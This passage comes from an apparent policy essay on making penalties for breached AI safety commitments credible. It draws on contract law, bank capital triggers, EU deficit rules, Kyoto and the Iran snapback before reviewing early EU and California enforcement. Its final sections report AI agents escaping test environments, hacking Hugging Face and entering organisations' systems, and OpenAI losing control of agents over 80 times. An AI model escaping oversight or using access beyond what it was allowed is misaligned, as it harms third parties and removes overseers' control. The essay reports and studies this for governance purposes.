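The arithmetic is the same as in Becker's rule for fines. A legislature can set a fine high enough to allow for undetected breaches, but two companies may not be able to do the same in a contract, because a court that considers only the proven breach may regard the extra amount as a penalty.

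Proof becomes harder if the provider checks its work with the same underlying AI model that produced it, because the work and the check may contain the same mistake. Bauer multiplies the basic chance of proof by one minus a measure of this overlap. With a basic chance of 85% and an overlap of 40%, the chance falls to 51%, so the pledge has to be almost twice the loss.

The rest of the model is more speculative. Bauer assumes that a court will recognise a legitimate interest in the human capability only if pledges of that kind would work in the market. But they work only if clients expect courts to enforce enough of the payment, so these expectations can be self-fulfilling. With the values Bauer chose for England, the expected multiple of the loss settles at either one or four, with a tipping point at 1.77. If insurers withdrew cover for long enough to push providers' available funds below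 1.77 times the loss, the multiple would fall to one and stay there even after the insurance returned.

Bauer's computer-checked proof covers the central steps of this argument, but it cannot show that courts behave as the model assumes. The model's values are calibrated rather than estimated from data on many contracts. The multiple of four for England comes from the Houssein loan, whose default interest rate was four times the ordinary rate, but nobody showed that the lender received four times its loss. Under Bauer's alternative assumptions, the tipping point ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2.

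Bauer also sets the American multiple at exactly one, which may be too strict, since section 356 allows for losses that are hard to prove. Bauer acknowledges that no court is known to have recognised maintaining human capability as a legitimate interest. Bauer runs Aegis Compliance and Strategies, which advises companies on compliance, and discloses this in the paper.

Even without the tipping point, the three limits give a customer a list of what to check before relying on a pledge: how often it could prove a failure, how much money the provider has, and what a court would enforce. If the third limit is the problem, the parties can try making the payment part of the price. Bauer calculates that a restrictive court then costs them at most the extra expense of drafting the contract that way.

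### Who the contract leaves out

Private parties can fix details that a regulator usually cannot. The hospital and the developer can name the evaluator, tie part of the price to the evaluator's certificate, choose an arbitrator and decide which country's law applies. They can set a sum that suits one hospital's patients and one use of the model, whereas a statute has to cover every provider. The hospital doesn't have to prove that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, as the European Commission must before it imposes a fine under Article 101. The parties can also revise the terms at each renewal without waiting for a legislature.

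The freedom to set remedies by contract depends on bargaining power. A government or a large bank may be able to negotiate a payment that the supplier owes if it skips an evaluation, but a small business will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, with their low liability caps and limits on which remedies the customer can seek.

People who are not customers have even less protection. If someone uses the model to attack a power station, the households that lose electricity normally have no claim under the hospital's contract. Since 1999, English law has allowed the parties to a contract to give an outsider the right to enforce a term, so the developer and the hospital could give that right to an evaluator or a safety charity. But they have little reason to, because it would make the contract harder to change.

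The parties can also waive a remedy when both would profit from the breach. Suppose the developer offers the hospital a 30% discount to accept the new model before the evaluation is complete. The hospital saves money, the developer keeps its €90 million from the early release, and neither has any reason to enforce the promise. Other people would bear the risk of an untested model, but under an ordinary contract they could not object.

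## Making it likely that the remedy will be imposed

A developer and its customer can agree to overlook a breach if both profit from it, and a public authority can be tempted to overlook one too. Once the fictional developer has skipped its evaluation, a €300 million fine cannot undo the early release. The authority would have to spend years in court, might lose, and might damage its relations with a company whose models many local businesses use. If the developer offers to run the evaluation now, accepting may seem sensible, but a developer that expects this has little reason to run it on time.

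### Why authorities hesitate to punish

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) distinguishes two kinds of threat. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked is describing what they would want to do anyway. Someone who threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would suffer by carrying it out, so they have no incentive to strike even after the employer refuses. They can still benefit from being bound by the threat, because if it works, they won't have to carry it out.

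Schelling lists several ways people can bind themselves to carry out a threat. They can stake their reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. Some police forces gave their officers numbered traffic tickets that could not be erased. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer cancel the ticket, so the driver gained nothing by making threats.

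Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, analysed this problem of time inconsistency in government policy. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If it could convince people that it would never build dams there, they would stay away. But people know that the government will find it worthwhile to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them.

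Kydland and Prescott's argument closely fits a breach of an AI commitment. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be the developer's decision whether to comply, and *π*<sub>2</sub> the authority's later decision whether to punish. Before the developer decides, *π*<sub>2</sub> is valuable because *x*<sub>1</sub> depends on what the developer expects *π*<sub>2</sub> to be. Afterwards *x*<sub>1</sub> is fixed, and an authority that picks the best *π*<sub>2</sub> for the current situation ignores that earlier influence. Kydland and Prescott stress that a policymaker may consider all the future effects of its decision and still choose badly, because the expectation that mattered was formed earlier.

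The required fine can rise sharply if the authority does not punish every breach it finds. Suppose the 30% chance of sanction used so far is really the chance of discovery. If the authority punishes only half the breaches it discovers, the chance of sanction falls to 15%, and the fine needed to offset a €90 million gain rises from €300 million to €600 million. That is the maximum under the EU's AI Act, and it would only make the developer indifferent between complying and not.

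Raising the fine may also make the authority less willing to impose it. Schelling notes that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, and gives the example of expensive imprisonment for overtime parking. If the authority imposed a €320 million fine every time it found a breach, a breach would cost the developer €96 million on average, which is enough to deter it. If the authority imposed a €600 million fine in only 40% of the cases it found, the average cost would fall to €72 million, which is too little to deter the developer.

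One option is to make the remedy automatic or nearly automatic. Governments have tried this with failing banks, excessive budget deficits, greenhouse gas emissions and Iran's nuclear programme.

### Capital triggers for US banks

A regulator has strong reasons to delay closing a struggling bank. Closure causes an immediate loss and a public dispute, and the bank might recover. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how regulators had treated troubled banks. *Bank Supervision*, its report, found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases, and proposed a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action against specific unsafe practices.

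Congress passed such a system the same year, called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories, mainly by capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the rules. A bank whose capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets is undercapitalised and must produce a plan to restore its capital. If a bank's tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less, the regulator must generally close it within 90 days. The regulator can choose another course only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees and both agencies document their reasons.

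The financial crisis was the system's first serious test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. All 270 caused losses to the deposit insurance fund, although preventing such losses was a principal goal of the law. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% at the 25 banks that failed without ever falling into those categories. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the system appeared to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

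The main fault was that the rules were triggered by a fall in capital, which usually comes well after bad loans and poor management have done their damage. Nearly half the 270 banks failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised. Regulators had noticed the trouble much earlier. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average, but Congress had made action compulsory only once capital fell and left earlier steps to the regulators' judgment. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or waited until the last days before the capital rules applied or the bank failed.

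These figures are a harsh test because they cover the banks that the threat had not kept out of trouble. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers. If so, the rule has succeeded in a way that a count of failures cannot show. Regulators also said that the rule helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait, so it seems to have worked in the situation Kydland and Prescott described.

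The same weakness reappeared in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed and cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. The Federal Reserve began working on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO again asked Congress to add triggers that don't depend on capital, such as poor management or concentrated lending. Congress had not added them by February 2026.

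For an AI commitment, a trigger based on harm would have the same defect as one based on capital, because it would apply only after a loss had occurred. A missing evaluation certificate is a much earlier signal.

### The EU's deficit rules

EU governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits to 3% of GDP or less. If one exceeds that limit, the other governments' finance ministers, meeting in the Council, can set deadlines for correction and eventually impose a fine. A 1997 regulation set strict time limits for each step, as the European Court of Justice noted when it ruled on them.

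By November 2003 both France and Germany had exceeded the limit. Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France* reports that the European Commission asked ministers to threaten both countries with penalties unless they cut their deficits by at least 0.8% of GDP in 2004 and brought them below 3% by 2005. The proposal did not get the majority it needed, and ministers instead passed a weaker text that welcomed the two governments' promises to improve.

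The Commission went to court and won only part of its case. The Irish Times' *EU court annuls decision to suspend budget pact* reported that in July 2004 the Court annulled the ministers' decision to put the procedure on hold, because they had not followed the rules. But the Court refused to review the failed vote because, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Full Court)* (2004), the proposal had not won the required majority, so there was no decision to challenge. Ministers could therefore stop a sanction by failing to agree on it, and they had good reason to be lenient, since any of their countries might be the next to face a sanction.

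In 2011 the EU changed the voting rule for fining countries that use the euro, so that a few friendly governments can no longer block a fine. Public Finance Focus' *European Commission calls for Spain and Portugal deficit fines to be dropped* (2016) explains that once ministers find that a country has not taken effective action, the Commission has 20 days to make a proposal on a fine, which is 0.2% of GDP by default. The proposal then takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days.

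The first real test came on 12 July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had fallen "significantly short" of the effort required of them (Council of the European Union, *Excessive deficit procedure*, 2016). Spain faced a fine of about €2 billion. The regulation allowed the European Commission to recommend a smaller fine, or none, in exceptional economic circumstances or if the government made a reasoned request. The Commission found no exceptional circumstances in either country, but both governments asked for a fine of zero. Portugal pointed to its earlier spending cuts and reforms, and promised to correct its deficit that year.

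On 27 July the Commission recommended cancelling both fines. On 8 August ministers decided not to reverse its proposal, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure*. The legal act for Spain is still titled a decision "on imposing a fine" (Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2016)).

The reform had made it harder for ministers to avoid imposing a fine, but the Commission could still avoid one by proposing to cancel it. Worse, the reversed vote now protected the cancellation, because a minister who wanted Spain to pay would have needed a qualified majority to change the Commission's proposal. The reasons for leniency were the usual ones, that the deficits had already happened and a fine would have made them larger.

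### Kyoto and Canada's withdrawal

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, limited industrial countries' emissions from 2008 to 2012. Its later compliance rules fixed the remedy by formula. For every tonne by which a country exceeded its limit, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. The extra 30% worked like interest on a loan and discouraged countries from putting off their cuts. The country would also have to submit a plan for getting back within its limits, and would lose the right to sell emission allowances.

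This formula left almost nothing to argue about in calculating the penalty, but it had two serious gaps. Governments had not yet negotiated the limits for the next period, so a country that expected a deduction could demand a looser limit to compensate, or refuse to accept any limit. The Protocol also allowed any country to leave on one year's notice.

Canada had agreed to bring its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were far above that target. In December 2011 its government announced it would withdraw. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said meeting the target would have cost about C$14 billion, mostly for allowances bought from other countries. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended and long before anyone could have applied the deduction.

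The remedy alone doesn't explain Canada's departure, since the government had opposed the treaty for years and the United States, its main trading partner, had never joined. Still, Canada's case shows that an automatic formula achieves little if the party in breach can leave before it applies. AI companies can escape even more easily from commitments that they can rewrite, which is why the fictional developer's revised promise keeps later amendments from applying to models already in training.

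### Snapback under the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions in the Security Council if Iran broke the deal, so the drafters required a vote to keep the old sanctions lifted rather than to reimpose them. Once any participant notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, or the sanctions would return automatically (UN News, 2025). Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto, because any one permanent member could restore the sanctions by blocking the resolution.

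France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the arrangements for six months also failed. The three governments said the sanctions came back into force at the end of September.

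The mechanism thus defeated the veto, as its designers intended, but applying the restored sanctions has been much harder. Russia and China hold that the notice was invalid and the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. The committee supervising the sanctions decides by consensus, so either country can block it. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how they opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the committee's panel of experts. In September 2026 they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026)). Britain insists that every UN member must still apply the sanctions, but Sedehi expects many states to treat the dispute as a reason not to.

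The countries that used the mechanism have also faced consequences for it. By mid-September 2026 the Council still had not agreed who would chair its committees that year, including those that deal with other conflicts. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, quoted in The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026), regards this as Russian retaliation for the return of the sanctions.

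Part of the legal dispute might have been avoidable. The nuclear deal's complaints procedure allowed up to 50 days of review by a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board, while the snapback in Resolution 2231 required only a notice. Russia, China and Iran argue that the three governments had to complete the longer procedure first. Sedehi points out that the same three governments had once rejected Iran's reasons for reducing its compliance on that ground. Schelling observed that people can weaken an opponent's commitment by arguing that its terms don't apply, and an overlap between two procedures makes this easy. A sentence stating whether the notice depended on the earlier steps would have helped, though it would hardly have won Russian cooperation.

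The reversed vote did not make anyone give notice promptly either. France told the Council that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments six years earlier, in 2019. The three governments acted only when their power to do so was about to expire, and even then offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed negotiations. An expiry date can therefore make a threat more credible as the date approaches, when those making the threat must act or lose the power to do so.

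It is hard to judge how well the threat of restored UN sanctions deterred Iran. Iran broke the deal's limits only after the United States had left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which left Iran with less to lose if the UN sanctions returned.

### Making a remedy easier to impose than to waive

A reversed default, as in the deficit rules and the snapback, takes the least effort of the available devices. It works best when a simple fact triggers it and it covers every step at which somebody could delay the remedy. The fictional developer's right to sell a new model could lapse after 30 days unless the evaluator had published a certificate, so no official would have to decide to punish a well-known company. A fine under Article 101 of the AI Act cannot work this way, because the European Commission has to establish fault, hear the provider and adopt a decision. The drawback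 of a reversed default is that mistakes take effect too. If the evaluator fell ill or its website failed, a compliant developer could not sell its new model until somebody intervened.

Delegation gives the decision to a body that suffers less from imposing the remedy. After Kydland and Prescott's article, research on monetary policy turned from binding rules towards changes in institutions, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, and many countries gave their central banks more independence. An AI enforcement body could similarly have a fixed budget, a narrow mandate and members whom ministers cannot dismiss over a single case. The European Commission is independent of national governments but also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government objects to its fines on technology companies. The Spanish and Portuguese fines showed that a body with many other responsibilities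 can find many reasons to forgive a breach.

Independence weakens democratic control over the authority. Mehta (2026), who proposes the new authority in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that it could also abuse its position by using safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities or by retaliating against laboratories that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta suggests legal limits on how the authority uses the data, judicial review, and an expiry date after which the legislature would have to renew its powers.

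With a deposit, or bond, the authority already holds the money when a breach occurs, so the developer has to argue for its return instead of the authority having to collect it. A deposit also solves the problem of a company that cannot pay. US mining law has long required companies to post a bond before they dig, to cover the cost of restoring the land.

The harder a breach is to see, the larger the deposit must be. If anyone can see that a certificate is missing, the developer is almost sure to lose its deposit, so €100 million would deter a breach worth €90 million to it. If the developer's capital costs 10% a year and the deposit earns 3%, holding the deposit costs it €7 million a year. If the chance of forfeiture were 30%, the deposit would have to exceed €300 million and would cost at least €21 million a year. A large developer could afford either deposit, but many start-ups could not.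 The body that decides on forfeiture should not receive the money, or it would profit from declaring breaches that had not happened.

Private rights to sue, which the Texas AI law does not give, allow a breach to be sanctioned even when the public authority is reluctant to act. Suppose the authority punishes half of the breaches discovered, and a competitor or customer successfully sues in 40% of the rest, with the developer paying the same amount in either case. The share of discovered breaches that lead to a sanction rises from 50% to 70%, the overall chance that a breach is sanctioned rises from 15% to 21%, and the required payment falls from €600 million to about €429 million. However, companies would face some weak claims brought in the hope of a settlement, and different courts might interpret the same commitment differently. Private claimants also drop claims when it suits them, so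 private rights to sue work better if several kinds of people have them.

Smaller sanctions are easier to impose because they take less political effort. Kyoto's compliance committee never applied its 1.3-tonne deduction to Canada, but in 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading over faults in its system for measuring emissions, and restored its trading rights later that year after Greece corrected the faults. But a sanction that is easy to impose may achieve nothing. GAO's 1991 study found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, and did not improve after milder measures.

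Finally, an authority can build a reputation for carrying out its threats. Carrying out a threat may do an authority more harm than good in one case but make its later threats more believable, so it has a reason to impose the remedy in its first clear cases even when a settlement would be cheaper. Schelling also thought that a commitment holds better if it rests on a principle than on an arbitrary number. If a published rule sets the fine at four times the gain, an official can defend that figure in negotiations because any discount would visibly break the rule.

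### The case for leaving some discretion

Officials who keep some discretion can avoid punishing the wrong company. GAO recognised the risk of such mistakes when it considered earlier triggers for banks. A trigger that catches more failing banks will also catch more healthy ones, and the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Dangerous AI models are presumably rare, so many alarms will be false. Suppose 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and a test catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the 190 safe ones. An automatic rule would withdraw 28 models, 19 of them safe. Some of those withdrawals would harm hospitals and businesses that relied on the models, and a few public mistakes could make the whole system lose its political support.

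Fixed rules also work badly in unexpected events. Bank regulators told GAO that the capital system was not designed for a decline as steep as that of 2007 and 2008. One industry group complained that the system made the downturn worse by forcing banks to hold on to capital just when they needed to use it. Similarly, an AI rule could do harm if it required a model to be withdrawn while companies were using it to fight a cyberattack.

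These objections apply strongly to automatic remedies that depend on uncertain measurements, but much less when the trigger is a plain fact, such as a missing certificate, and the remedy is easy to reverse. A schedule could therefore stop new sales automatically when a certificate is missing, and leave fines and withdrawal to a decision-maker who has heard the developer's case.

Where exceptions are necessary, the bank closure rule is a useful model. The regulator may depart from the 90-day limit only if a second body agrees and the regulator records why another course would be better. An AI authority that waived a remedy could likewise have to publish its reasons within a few days, so that waiving would take more work than enforcing. The rule should apply equally to the largest companies. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that big banks with too little capital were more likely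 than small ones to get financial help or extra time, and a government that depends on one developer's models may be just as lenient with that developer.

### Proposals for AI

Several writers have proposed using these devices for advanced AI. Nobody has yet put their ideas into practice, so the bank, budget and treaty records are the best available guide to how the proposals might work.

Mehta's scheme, which dates from July 2026, borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules adopted after the financial crisis. It covers the models that laboratories use internally. Just as a bank with riskier assets needs more capital, a laboratory with a riskier model would need larger "buffers", meaning more testing, stricter isolation from networks, more frequent audits or slower deployment. The first of three measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

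ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the effective computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. Both *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the sector. If a laboratory connects its model to twice as many systems and *R* rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the score doubles and the required safeguards increase.

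The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives less weight to testers who lack independence or access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent team count as 1,000 if the team can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if it can only send the model questions. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

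Mehta has learned from some of the banks' difficulties. The basic requirements depend on past measurements, which makes them harder to manipulate around a release date, but a dangerous result on a test chosen in advance could lead to tighter controls at once, the kind of early trigger GAO wanted for banks. Standard tables would set the values of *A* and *R* to stop laboratories from choosing flattering assumptions, and outside auditors could check the values.

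Mehta's scheme is only partly automatic. When capabilities across the industry grow quickly, a published index would signal that all buffers should rise. A government coordinator would have to respond publicly but would decide how much to raise them. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, and the two US agencies that Mehta suggests for the role have no power to compel reports. Mehta also acknowledges that AI capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet for an auditor to add up, and that nobody could rescue the system after a failure as a central bank can by lending money. The paper proposes triggers for new duties but leaves remedies for laboratories that refuse to comply outside its scope.

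The draft treaty against superintelligence goes further and lists responses to a violation, but each requires a decision by its executive council. The EU's deficit rules failed in 2003 because they relied on a similar decision. The drafters could borrow the snapback and let restrictions apply unless the council voted to lift them. Researchers have also suggested AI chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. If an international body controlled the renewals, a state in breach would lose computing power without anyone seizing its hardware. The state might still disable the licence check, or leave the treaty and keep its chips, much as Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol while over its emissions target.

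Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on a threat between states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a country seeking dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalating to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think states are already close to it.

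In Schelling's terms, this could be a threat that a state would want to carry out, because a government that believed a rival was about to become all-powerful would have strong reason to stop it. The threat of a mild response, such as quietly corrupting a training run, is also believable because the attacker would have little to lose. Severe threats are again time-inconsistent, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war that the attacker would want even less than a rival's lead in AI.

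Critics, including analysts at the research organisation RAND, have questioned whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state may not know how far a rival's secret AI project has advanced. Developers can spread their computing over several sites or protect it underground, and sabotage might delay a project by only a few months. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the threat also needs a clearer trigger, set early enough to leave time for a response. Vagueness about what would provoke an attack is riskier here than in nuclear deterrence, which survived a good deal of it, because a state might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and attack a rival that had broken no agreement.

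## Judging the AI penalties now in force by their first uses

A threatened penalty becomes more or less believable each time an authority has a chance to impose it. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and California has been able to fine the largest developers since January. Neither appears to have fined anyone by early December, but their first steps give some evidence about how the penalties work.

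### What to measure

The number of breaches an authority finds means little without an estimate of how many it misses, which random audits can provide. Suppose complaints and company reports lead an authority to three breaches in a year among 50 developers. It also audits ten developers chosen at random and finds a breach at two of them. That suggests about ten breaches among all 50, so complaints and company reports uncovered roughly 30%. With only ten audits, the true figure could be very different, but the estimate is still better than a guess.

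Time to decision should be measured from the breach to the end of any appeal, because the company may keep profiting until then. Anyone judging a fine should compare it with both the company's gain from the breach and the chance of sanction. The amount the authority collects after an appeal matters more than the amount it announces, since courts can reduce or cancel the fine.

An authority can tell from repeat breaches whether a sanction changed a developer's behavior, but only after many releases. Suppose a developer skips one evaluation in four, pays a fine, and then completes the next four. It may have reformed, but if it still had a one-in-four chance of skipping each evaluation, it would complete four in a row 32% of the time.

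### The EU procedure for a fine

The European Commission set out its procedure in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. It can request information or evaluate a model before it opens formal proceedings. For an evaluation, it can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the weights and source code. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which should make it harder for the provider to learn which tests its model faces. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider in the previous 12 months.

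In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It must find a prima facie infringement, meaning one that the evidence appears to support at first sight, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. In the fictional case, the skipped evaluation might be enough to suggest an infringement, but it would not by itself show urgent danger. A provider might also challenge the power in court, because it comes from the Commission's own regulation, while Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission only request measures.

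After the Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the other documents in full. Any of them who takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission. No one is given access to the Commission's internal documents.

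The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's decision except the five-year limitation period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce payment.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case. If a business customer's complaint started the case, the customer can comment before it closes. The Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks a commitment, the measures the Commission requested prove ineffective, or the model's systemic risk changes significantly. This makes it harder for a company to escape a penalty by settling, provided somebody checks whether it keeps its promises.

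### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

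Those 30 or so companies are the closest available figure to a count of breaches under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. A missing summary is easy to spot, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores the request. But some of the companies may have a valid explanation. For example, a provider whose models were all on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office then turned to several incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner had mistakenly given it access to the real internet (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*).

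On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said they had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If the Commission depends on journalists to learn of some incidents, it is less likely to find a breach than one would expect from the reporting duty.

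KultureGeek reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Formal proceedings against both could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the answers.

Any case would have to show that the Act applied to models in testing. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts believe the Act covers only models already on the market. The Commission may have a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. The breach would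 then be the company's poor risk assessment, whether or not the escaped model was on the market.

OpenAI's duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine it only on 2 August 2026, after the attack. OpenAI could therefore argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid this objection by focusing on any failure that continued into August.

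The limitation period is unlikely to be an obstacle. If the relevant conduct ended in July, the five-year period began then and restarted with the questions of 6 November, so the Commission has until November 2031. Further steps could extend this to July 2036, not counting time in court.

### Dialogue first, and the pressure on Brussels

The AI Office regards technical talks with providers as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has held these talks since 2025 to clarify the rules and help providers improve how they assess and reduce risks. It plans to continue and perhaps intensify them, and may use its formal powers when the talks are not enough.

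This approach makes most sense for vague duties. Nobody has yet settled what an adequate assessment of systemic risk contains, and a developer will probably discuss its weaknesses more openly if an honest answer is unlikely to bring an immediate fine. Talks also need fewer people than a contested case. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but the EU must first agree its 2027 budget. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

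Talks are less useful with companies that do not take part, and the second set of August requests went to such companies. Talks may also achieve little with a company that takes part only to gain time. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission in an open letter to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the credibility of the whole system depends on penalties being used when appropriate.

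Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident. The six months end on 2 February 2027, so proceedings opened in December or January would still fall within them. In November, a second open letter, which Uuk describes, asked EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, up to and including fines and the removal of models from the market. It also asked for more capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

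The US government, however, is pressing the EU not to fine American companies. After the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". This threat worsens the problem of time inconsistency, because a fine on an American AI developer could now cost Europe much more than the legal work.

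The Google case is mixed evidence of how the Commission will penalize AI developers. The Commission announced a large fine on an American company even though it could expect an angry response. But the €890 million fine is well below 1% of the worldwide turnover of Google's parent company, and the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10%. Developers may reasonably expect AI fines to be far below the ceiling too. It is not known whether Trump's threat has delayed any step under the AI Act.

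### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. It claims that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

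The complaint also covers later discoveries. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company then refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

Bonta based the complaint on two older laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance, which deals with harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of money obtained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also wants the court to make OpenAI introduce monitoring systems and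 secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and the state is not seeking that law's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A breach of SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the state can use a violation of another law to show that a business practice was "unlawful".

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press, as reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents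 that depart from their instructions. OpenAI said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

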